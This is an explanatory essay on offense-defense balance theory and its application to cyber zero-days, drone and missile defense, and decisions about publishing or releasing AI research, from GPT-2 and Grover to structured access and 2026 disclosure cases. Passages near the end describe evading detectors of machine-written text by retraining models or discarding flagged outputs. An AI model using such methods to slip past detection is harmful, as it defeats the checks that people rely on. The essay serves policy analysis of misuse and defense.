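# Offense-defense balance research on AI, new technologies and publishing scientific knowledge

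## What the offense-defense balance is and how it changes with investment

The offense-defense balance, a concept from international relations, describes how easy it is to carry out an attack relative to defending against one, for a given kind of conflict and set of actors. Political scientists developed it to explain why some periods saw more wars and arms races than others, and later writers have applied it to cyberattacks, drones and artificial intelligence. In 2019, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which housed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both sides invest more in a dangerous technology. In 2020, researchers there asked whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others guard against misuse.

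### The security dilemma and the ratio of costs

The modern version of the concept comes from Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis observed that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large also threatened any country with a coast or colonies. Two states that both want only peace can therefore end up arming against each other. Jervis argued that the severity of this problem depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

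Jervis then distinguished two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, each state can answer a rival's buildup with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. When striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. Before 1914, most European leaders expected a short, cheap war that the first mover would win, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, later listed ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely and tested the theory on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China.

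Most later work kept the question of how much each side must spend and treated timing separately. In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment an attacker needs to win, so if it takes $3 million of offense to beat $1 million of defense, the balance is 3:1. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

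Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who complained that the theory had no agreed definition of its central variable and that nobody could measure it. They offered their ratio as the definition and argued that the critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measurement. Scholars still disagree about whether to count only technology or also geography, military doctrine and morale, and about whether to apply the balance to single operations or whole wars. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that the balance does affect whether deterrence holds, but rejects the idea that states can escape the security dilemma by visibly choosing defensive weapons. The term has even more meanings in the cyber domain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds it used for stability, extent of damage, vulnerability to coercion and inconvenience, and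 concludes that asking which side the balance favors is "probably not so useful", since the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That goal is reasonable, but pursuing it still requires knowing what changes the balance.

### From a ratio to a function

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) is by Ben Garfinkel, then a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford, and Allan Dafoe, then director of GovAI. They were dissatisfied with defining the balance as a fixed ratio because this assumes that the size of a conflict makes no difference and that victory is all or nothing.

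Lynn-Jones's definition implies that if $3 million of offense just beats $1 million of defense, then $6 million of offense just beats $2 million of defense, but this need not be true. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids the assumption by taking the defender's forces as given, so the balance varies with what the defender spends. Neither definition suits conflicts such as a campaign of cyberattacks on another country's infrastructure, where success is a matter of degree and depends partly on luck.

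Garfinkel and Dafoe replaced the ratio with a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what attacker and defender each invest:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's investment, and S is any measure of success that fits the case, such as the area of territory captured or a yes-or-no outcome. Investment can be measured in dollars, military capabilities or the utility each side gives up. Utility matters most for strategy but is the hardest to measure.

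Two measures of the balance follow from this function. For *ratio-for-success*, one sets a target S* and divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that reaches the target:

R_S*(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

A higher number means an easier attack, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 turns into one third. For *success-from-a-ratio*, one fixes the spending ratio instead. If the defender spends R* times as much as the attacker, the attacker can expect

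F_R*(D) = F(D/R*, D)

Both measures depend on D, so both can change as a conflict grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it offensive scaling when a measure rises with D, and defensive scaling when the measure falls as D rises. In OD-scaling, growing investment by both sides favors offense at first and defense later.

A defender who walls off half a border, for example, gains little because an attacker can go around the wall. Walling off the other half makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940.

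### The zero-day model

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows of and the defender does not. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility exploited four of them in the Windows operating system. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a system with N flaws, which attacker and defender both search for. One unit of effort turns up one flaw on average, and a flaw that the defender finds is no longer a zero-day. The attacker's expected stock of zero-days is then

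E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these values:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
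| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws. Past that point, the defender's wider coverage takes away more than the attacker's extra discoveries add. At an effort of 10, the defender covers every way in, so further attacking effort gains nothing. This is called defensive saturation. An attacker who works twice as hard as the defender expects 1.8 zero-days when the defender's effort is 1, 5 zero-days when it is 5, and none when it is 10.

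Ratio-for-success follows the same curve. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort when the defender invests 1, a defender-to-attacker ratio of 0.9. The attacker needs only 2 units when the defender invests 5, a ratio of 2.5, but 10 units when the defender invests 9, which brings the ratio back to 0.9. If the defender invests more than 9, no amount of attacker effort is enough.

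In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that finding and fixing flaws does little to stop attackers, because they are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find. The model gives the same result at the left-hand end of the curve, where effort is low. Garfinkel and Dafoe disagree with Rescorla only about what happens when effort becomes large relative to the number of flaws.

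The result rests on three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear during the period, and discovery grows linearly with effort until no flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered relaxing each assumption and concluded that reasonable changes, such as diminishing returns to effort, leave the basic mechanism in place. Correlation, however, favors the defender. If both sides use similar tools that find similar flaws, the defender will already know more of what the attacker finds. In the extreme case, where equal effort always turns up the same flaws, the attacker never gets a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimized tools might well produce more overlap than human searchers do, possibly enough to offset the attacker's early gain, and they called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

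The assumption about new flaws seems the weakest, because programmers keep writing code. Garfinkel and Dafoe allowed for this in their long-run forecast. They expected defense to gain a decisive advantage only if tools let defenders find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, faster than new ones appear.

The model also treats everyone with an interest in patching the system as a single defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. If an attacker spends something and the defender spends nothing, the attacker will have the advantage, whatever the function looks like at higher levels of spending. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender chooses and commits to a budget first, and the attacker then responds. Defensive spending then has a second benefit,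 which Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out. It may deter an attacker from looking for a flaw that the defender will probably find first, or whose damage the defender will quickly repair.

### Why invasions show the same pattern

Military writers had noticed something similar in land warfare. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain density of troops along a front, and that below this density the attacker can mass its forces at a weak point and break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple model of this argument. The defender does not know where along the front the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at as few points as it can. Advancing is harder than holding ground, so the attacker must outnumber the defender locally by some ratio, and crowding limits how many troops either side can use at one point. Garfinkel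 and Dafoe measure the attacker's success by the size of the force that gets through.

Consider an example with ten points and a required ratio of 2:1, where one unit of force is the most that fits at one point. When both armies have size 1, a force of 0.8 breaks through. This rises to 1.2 at sizes 2 and 3, falls back to 0.8 at size 4, and reaches zero at size 5. At size 5, the defender has half the maximum at every point, so an attacker who fills a point has exactly twice as many troops there and uses up all of them beating the defenders.

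The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the middle of the curve. Allied deception led Germany to spread its forces over many plausible landing sites, while the Allies concentrated on five beaches and had congestion on at least one. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every site more easily. This counterfactual is weak evidence for OD-scaling. Stronger evidence is that a far more complicated model, published by Stephen Biddle and colleagues in 1991 with several dozen parameters, also yields OD-scaling.

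Garfinkel and Dafoe identified four properties that the two cases share. Together they are sufficient for OD-scaling, though not necessary:

- *Local defense superiority.* Where the defender covers a way in to the maximum, an attack there achieves approximately nothing.
- *Defensive saturation.* Above some level of investment, the defender covers every way in to the maximum.
- *Gap exploitation.* At some lower level, the attacker's coverage of at least one way in substantially exceeds the defender's, and an attack there is likely to achieve something.
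- *Aggregative success.* The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, more investment by both sides eventually favors the defender because each point can be covered well enough to be safe whatever the attacker does. A flaw stays fixed once it is found and fixed, and a stretch of front can hold only so many soldiers. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) analyzes a game in which no level of coverage makes a point safe. The attacker needs to breach only one of C weak points, and in equilibrium a defender with budget X facing an attacker with budget Y gets a payoff of X/(2CY), so long as X is less than C × Y. This is the payoff the defender would get at a single point against an attacker with C times the budget. With equal budgets, the defender's payoff is one half when there is one weak point and one twentieth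 when there are ten. Doubling both budgets doesn't change the payoff, because the formula depends only on their ratio and the number of weak points.

### Missiles and drones

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose that a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles and divides them evenly among the targets. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q. With A missiles and D interceptors, the expected number of hits is

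E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.8 and every surviving missile hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. Growth on both sides favors the attacker at every scale. To reverse this, the ship would need something close to a wall of interceptors around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that this was possible, because so many missiles in the air would interfere with and destroy one another.

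Using a swarm of drones to defend against another swarm is a similar problem, except that drones can hover in place, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. This makes it easier to imagine a defender filling the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered OD-scaling in this case plausible but far from certain. Such attacks were still speculative when they wrote in 2019, and they noted that their result would matter less if guns turned out to be a better defense than drones.

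### Three ways technology shifts the balance

New technology can create a new form of conflict, as it did with cyberattacks. It can also change the contest success function of an existing one. For example, armies of a given size could expect to do worse when attacking with early twentieth-century weapons than with mid-nineteenth-century ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's third pathway, the function stays the same but its inputs change, because societies grow richer or weapons become cheaper and more capable. This pathway had received the least attention, but they expected it to become more important as conflict becomes more automated, since running another copy of a program costs very little.

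They also thought it the most predictable of the three. In a shorter essay for a policy audience, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they explained that a new kind of weapon limits what anyone can foresee, because both sides have to work out new tactics by trial and error. The first dreadnought battleships were a new kind of weapon, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a change in quantity. They thought automated discovery of software flaws was mainly a change in quantity too, a view that AI tools have tested in practice since 2025. The line between the pathways is blurry here, though, because automation alters the function as well as the effort if it makes the two sides' discoveries more alike.

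### Whether a shift toward defense brings peace

Garfinkel and Dafoe declined to draw conclusions about war and peace from this. They noted serious arguments against the traditional view that offensive advantage encourages arms races and war. James Fearon had suggested that when offense dominates on land, the outcome of a war is harder to predict, which may deter cautious leaders. Erik Gartzke had argued that an offensive advantage in cyberspace can support defense in the physical world.

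Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two identical states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, extending a model from Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). They found that the states' welfare is highest when defense has a strong advantage, lowest when the offensive advantage is intermediate, and somewhat higher again when offense is strongly favored.

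On the familiar left side of the U, where peace holds, a growing offensive advantage forces each state to spend more on arms to deter the other, leaving less money for everything else. Once war becomes the only equilibrium, states put less into the fighting as the offensive advantage grows, because extra arms matter most when attack and defense are evenly matched. Wars also end sooner. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), where m is the offensive advantage. At m = 1, where neither side is favored, half of all operations end in stalemate and a war lasts two operations on average. At m = 10, the chance of stalemate is one in eleven and the average is 1.1 operations.

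Bressler and colleagues' main historical example is Japan's Sengoku period, more than a century of civil war among warlords whose castles were hard to take. Siege cannon and permanent professional armies made conquest feasible, and unification in 1600 led to the long peace of the Edo period. They strongly qualify this reasoning. Leaders have often overestimated the advantage of offense and started wars they expected to be quick, as Germany did in 1941 and Iraq in 1980. Voluntary federation brings the gains of unification without war. And when even certain victory would leave the attacker worse off than peace, as may be true between nuclear powers, the offense-defense balance no longer affects the decision to attack.

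In this model, a shift toward defense can leave a state system worse off if offense was strongly favored and the balance moves only part of the way back, because wars grow longer and armies larger before deterrence becomes cheap. The benefit at the offensive end comes largely from conquest, which removes the rival and so the need for arms. A criminal group that breaks into a company's network doesn't remove a rival or end an arms race, so the right side of the U applies poorly to most cyberattacks.

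## The case for caution in publishing AI research

Knowledge, like investment, can shift the offense-defense balance, and a published finding reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which side gains more.

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a debate that began in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. Both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the vendor time to fix it. They doubted that this practice would work as well for AI research as it does for software.

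### What attackers gain

Publication helps an attacker only if the attacker would not have gained the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor counterfactual possession. Attackers may make the discovery themselves, if they have the expertise and resources, or get it from other attackers.

To misuse a published finding, an attacker must be able to understand and apply it. Some attackers never read scientific papers or could not follow them. Some papers contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless to an attacker without a large investment in equipment and further know-how. Defensive research can also help attackers, since they can study the design of a detection system to learn what to avoid.

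These two factors pull in opposite directions as an attacker's skill rises. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use a finding but not to make it. As a rough illustration, multiply the chance that an actor can apply the finding by the chance that the actor would not otherwise have had it. The numbers here are invented:

| Actor | Can apply it | Would not otherwise have it | Effect of publication |
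|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Skilled group | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Leading state laboratory | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

Publishing a finding gives a new capability to people who could use it but could not have discovered it themselves. This group is larger when only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery, or when the finding takes almost no skill to use, as with ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw.

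Who benefits from a publication depends on what researchers release. A new insight helps highly capable actors who were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less capable actors, who could not rebuild it from the paper as an expert could. A model's trained parameters, or weights, help people who cannot afford to train the model. Who falls into each group has probably changed since 2020, because AI coding agents now let less skilled people turn a paper into working code. Shevlane and Dafoe had already warned that publishing a paper without code often prompts others to write it.

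### What defenders gain

For defenders too, the value of publication depends on whether they already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one an attacker will use, and it adds little when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that the defenders against AI misuse are often large technology companies with many AI researchers. These companies are among the most likely to make the discovery on their own, so publication may help them less than it helps a poorly funded attacker.

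Three more factors apply only to defenders. Publication may lead more people to look for a solution. Whether an effective solution exists depends on how fundamental the weakness is and whether anyone can detect the attack. Solutions also vary in how hard they are to spread. A website's owner can change its code in one place, but some remedies require millions of people to replace hardware or change their habits.

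Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a clash between two professions whose disclosure habits reflected how easily each could repair its products.

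The case for publishing pathogen research is stronger when scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, but some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine. Research on uranium enrichment is the most one-sided example. If scientists had published it in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, since centrifuge designs don't help with building bunkers. However, Shevlane and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons may deter an attack.

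### Why social weaknesses are hard to patch

AI systems automate tasks that normally take human intelligence, so people can use them to impersonate other people. In 2019, criminals used speech-generating software to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognizing people by their voices, which is useful and can't be removed with a software update. Telling everyone to distrust familiar voices would make every honest call harder.

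Software that detects artificial speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing power and deal with false alarms about real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news, researchers filtered out the articles its detector caught. The remaining articles were harder to detect until the researchers retrained the detector on many new examples.

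Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that the security value of publishing AI research will be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and that this will happen more often than in computer security. They did not count cases or estimate the fraction. Their comparison with software is persuasive for impersonation and disinformation, but weaker for AI research on finding software flaws, which defenders can still fix with a patch.

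Their conclusion also covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth, faster research, international cooperation and public oversight of laboratories, so a paper that harms security may still be worth publishing. The main argument also excludes accidents, although an appendix explains how to include them. Researchers can often fix the technology that would cause an accident, which may justify delaying publication until they have.

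### If someone else will publish anyway

Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by pointing out that another group will soon publish the same result, or that most of it is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set both arguments aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

A rule that researchers should disregard what others would publish overstates the effect of a single paper. If a rival's paper would have given attackers the same knowledge a month later, the first paper only gave it to them a month sooner. The rule makes more sense as a policy for a whole field. Suppose ten groups hold the same dangerous result and everyone would be safer if all ten kept it back. If each group publishes because it expects the others to, all ten will publish and their expectations will prove correct.

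Restraint by separate groups is unreliable. If ten groups could each publish the same dangerous finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Restraint therefore works best where a journal, funder or advisory board can coordinate the decision. A group that holds back alone may give up the benefits of publishing and gain little security.

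The rule is harder to defend for knowledge already in print, because the field cannot withdraw it. Shevlane and Dafoe's best argument for applying it even then is that small steps add up. They advise researchers to judge the family of methods a paper will lead to. Work on generating images, for instance, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. This is a good reason to count a paper's share of a growing risk, but the size of that share still depends partly on what was already known.

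Delaying publication has value even if a researcher expects a rival to publish the same result in a year, as long as defenders would use that year to prepare.

### Precedents from biology

Biologists had faced these decisions before. In 2001 an Australian team published in full a study in which it had unexpectedly made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far more lethal. Most of the controversy came afterward, from critics who feared that someone could apply the method to smallpox. Other virologists replied that earlier papers had already made the result predictable, an argument of the kind Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude.

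In 2005, scientists published the complete genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and a reconstruction of the virus. Shortly before publication, US health officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government, to review the work. The board unanimously supported publishing it because it judged that the benefits to science outweighed the risk of misuse. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected that the sequence amounted to the design of a weapon. The dispute was largely over whether drug and vaccine developers would gain more from the sequence than attackers would.

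The board took a different view of two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had studied how the virus might become able to spread between mammals. As NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* recounts, the board for the first time recommended that journals publish the conclusions but remove details. The US government passed this request to *Science* and *Nature* in December. Fouchier's team disagreed, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, and *Nature*'s editor said that access to full details was essential for public health.

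Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that both journals agreed in principle to the cuts, on the condition that the government create a way for researchers who needed the missing details to get them. Officials had no workable system when the board met again in March 2012.

After the authors revised their papers and the board heard new evidence about the virus in the wild, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods and data that the board had first wanted removed.

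Two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors explain most of the reversal. The board no longer thought the papers gave attackers enough to cause harm directly, and it saw more ways for defenders to use them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) said the findings applied directly to surveillance of the virus, because health workers could look for the same changes in birds. The six votes against Fouchier's paper show that experts with the same information could still weigh these factors differently.

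The NSABB (2012) also used a more permissive standard than Shevlane and Dafoe's. It supported unrestricted communication unless people could directly misuse the information in a way that posed a significant and immediate risk. A paper that gives attackers one of several steps they need can pass that test even if it doesn't help defenders.

### Structured access

The journals could not find a way to give the H5N1 details only to people who would use them well. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that AI developers have an option that publishers of research lack. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it remotely, without giving them a file they could copy.

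Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information is a poor substitute because there is rarely a level of technical know-how that lets people do good but not harm. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. Users either could not run it or found replacement code online and could use it fully. Published information also spreads from person to person, and nobody can take it back.

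Structured access combines two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use a model, for what purpose and how much. A developer can build them into the model or apply them through rules, for example by vetting customers, monitoring requests and closing the accounts of people who break the terms. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Both kinds work best when the model runs on the developer's servers. If it runs on a user's computer, the developer cannot see what the user does, and technical protections against tampering may fail.

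The developer can still allow some outside study. Researchers might submit a tool that examines the model's inner workings and receive only the results. Smaller laboratories may not be able to afford such arrangements, so Shevlane suggested a shared platform that would host many developers' models and set common rules. None of these arrangements prevents a rival from training a similar model from scratch.

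One objection to structured access is that it gives too much power to developers, who also have a commercial interest in selling access. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments do for shops that sell alcohol. He also questioned whether open release spreads power, since it lets everyone use a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Some tools mostly help those who are already powerful. Making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power to arrest people, and employees cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor their bosses.

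These are good arguments against equating openness with equality. But the objection remains unanswered where no outside body sets the rules, because the developer then decides alone.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic applied structured access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model for defensive security work, as could more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

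Anthropic reported the flaws it had found to the software's maintainers. For many flaws that still had no fix, it published only a cryptographic hash, which lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, provided they met its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic treated this as a deadline for defenders, but someone who rejected Shevlane and Dafoe's rule might have treated it as a reason to release the model at once.

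The program also illustrates the objection about power. Anthropic chose which organizations could search their software first, and everyone else depended on the fixes those organizations produced. In October it opened a wider program with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. In June the US government used export controls to suspend all access to a successor, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access for some US organizations with the government's approval. The kind of outside control Shevlane had in mind is therefore possible, but here one government held the power, and users elsewhere had no say.

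### The cryptography results of 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results found by AI on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. One result was a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two US encryption standards. Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic then published the work so that other researchers could check it.

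Shevlane and Dafoe's factors favor that decision. Attackers cannot apply the result, because it needs large quantum computers that do not exist and far more computation than known attacks. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Defenders can act now by choosing stronger settings, combining methods that rest on different mathematics and designing systems in which a method can be replaced quickly. However, the panel expects the attack to improve, so the line of research is riskier than this one paper.

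Anthropic had followed a similar procedure with an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It told HAWK's designers in June and published in July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the US standards process. The withdrawal caused little disruption because HAWK was still only a candidate.

Anthropic and OpenAI made the opposite choice about a separate set of weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had found these weaknesses separately, reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods. Switching to the newer post-quantum standards, which do not share the weaknesses, would solve the problem, but it is slow. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that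 US agencies have until 2035 to finish the move. Announcing the danger without the method lets defenders start switching while giving attackers less useful information, although attackers still learn that a search could succeed.

Two companies found such weaknesses independently, so others probably can too, and secrecy is likely only to delay them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted more than secrecy and asked the laboratories to pause this research. It is unclear whether all of them did. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose company sells encryption products, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, arguing that adversaries could make the same discoveries while legitimate researchers wait (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

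## The case for open release and for defensive technology

Goldwasser's worry, that caution holds back defenders while adversaries carry on, was also the main complaint against OpenAI in 2019. That February the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse.

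### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then used staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, while watching for misuse. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. It hoped to learn from each version before releasing the next, and to give researchers and the public time to prepare. It also gave four outside research groups early access under legal agreements.

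OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign that they had carried it out. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. The missing evidence about criminals matters more, because states could probably have built such a model themselves, while criminals skilled enough to hide may still have gained from the release.

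GPT-2's text was already convincing. In a Cornell test, readers found hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger versions was about 75%, roughly the same as for real *New York Times* articles.

OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate at recognizing text from the full GPT-2 model, but half the samples in that test were machine-written. Suppose only 100 of a website's 10,000 articles are machine-written, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so more than four in five flags would be false. Attackers could also make detection harder by retraining the model. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, a simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to keep relying on other signals, such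 as how many accounts share an IP address.

### The critics' case

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built the fake-news model Grover. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers argued that the model was too weak to do much harm, because an attacker would need a lot of human labor to direct it. Zellers added that serious attackers could easily train something bigger, and that researchers could not study attacks and defenses properly without the model's weights.

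*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), the team's paper on Grover, puts the cost of the largest version at $10,000 for data and $25,000 for training. Its results also support Zellers's third reason. A mid-sized Grover distinguished the largest version's articles from human-written ones with 80% accuracy, compared with 68% for BERT, another language model of about the same size. The largest Grover reached 92% on its own articles.

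However, the same paper suggests that defenders could have made a good start with smaller models. A detector trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover did no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%. Zellers's team also released Grover in stages. It published the smaller models in June, sent the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied, and released it publicly in September. Zellers disliked vetting applicants under rules his team had made up. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage people from releasing an attack before a defense was ready.

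Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI on the grounds that these models were not dangerous. When his company released its own model, CTRL, he accepted that such models were dangerous and, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, treated the danger as a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, in which defenders need access to the tools that attackers might use. CTRL's main advance was to let users set the genre, subject and style of its text with keywords. That weakened Zellers's first argument, since he had thought existing models safe partly because they were hard to steer.

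Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, set out to show that holding back GPT-2 was pointless. *OpenGPT-2* explains how they and their colleagues rebuilt the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published it before OpenAI released its own. Many people found the work useful, and in April 2023 the training dataset still had close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

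Gokaslan and Cohen's success shows that many people could have copied GPT-2, but earlier publication had made it easier. They started from Grover's published code and reused many of its settings. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, so a rival's publication was not inevitable. Shevlane and Dafoe add that critics who point to well-funded attackers are choosing the people whom secrecy affects least. A state can afford to pay $35,000 for a model, which a teenager probably can't.

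### Using the detector against itself

Publishing a detector lets attackers test their articles against it. Suppose a detector catches 92 of every 100 articles that a model writes. An attacker who has the same detector can discard those 92 and publish the other eight, which the detector won't catch. The attacker has to generate about twelve articles for each one published, but this takes little time if the model writes an article in seconds.

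For this reason Shevlane and Dafoe saw a case against making detectors freely available. The Grover paper reports that selecting among outputs worked poorly for long articles. A website can also keep its detector private, or retrain it as Grover's developers did. OpenAI published its detector's code to help other researchers, though it acknowledged that this could also help people evade the detector.

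### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In June 2019 OpenAI began working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- *Researchers* should report a paper's purpose, likely consequences and computing cost, and should make a habit of discussing the consequences.
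- *Research leaders* should review consequences early in a project and commend people who identify harmful ones.
- *Conferences and journals* should assess how carefully authors have considered the consequences, and should set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish.

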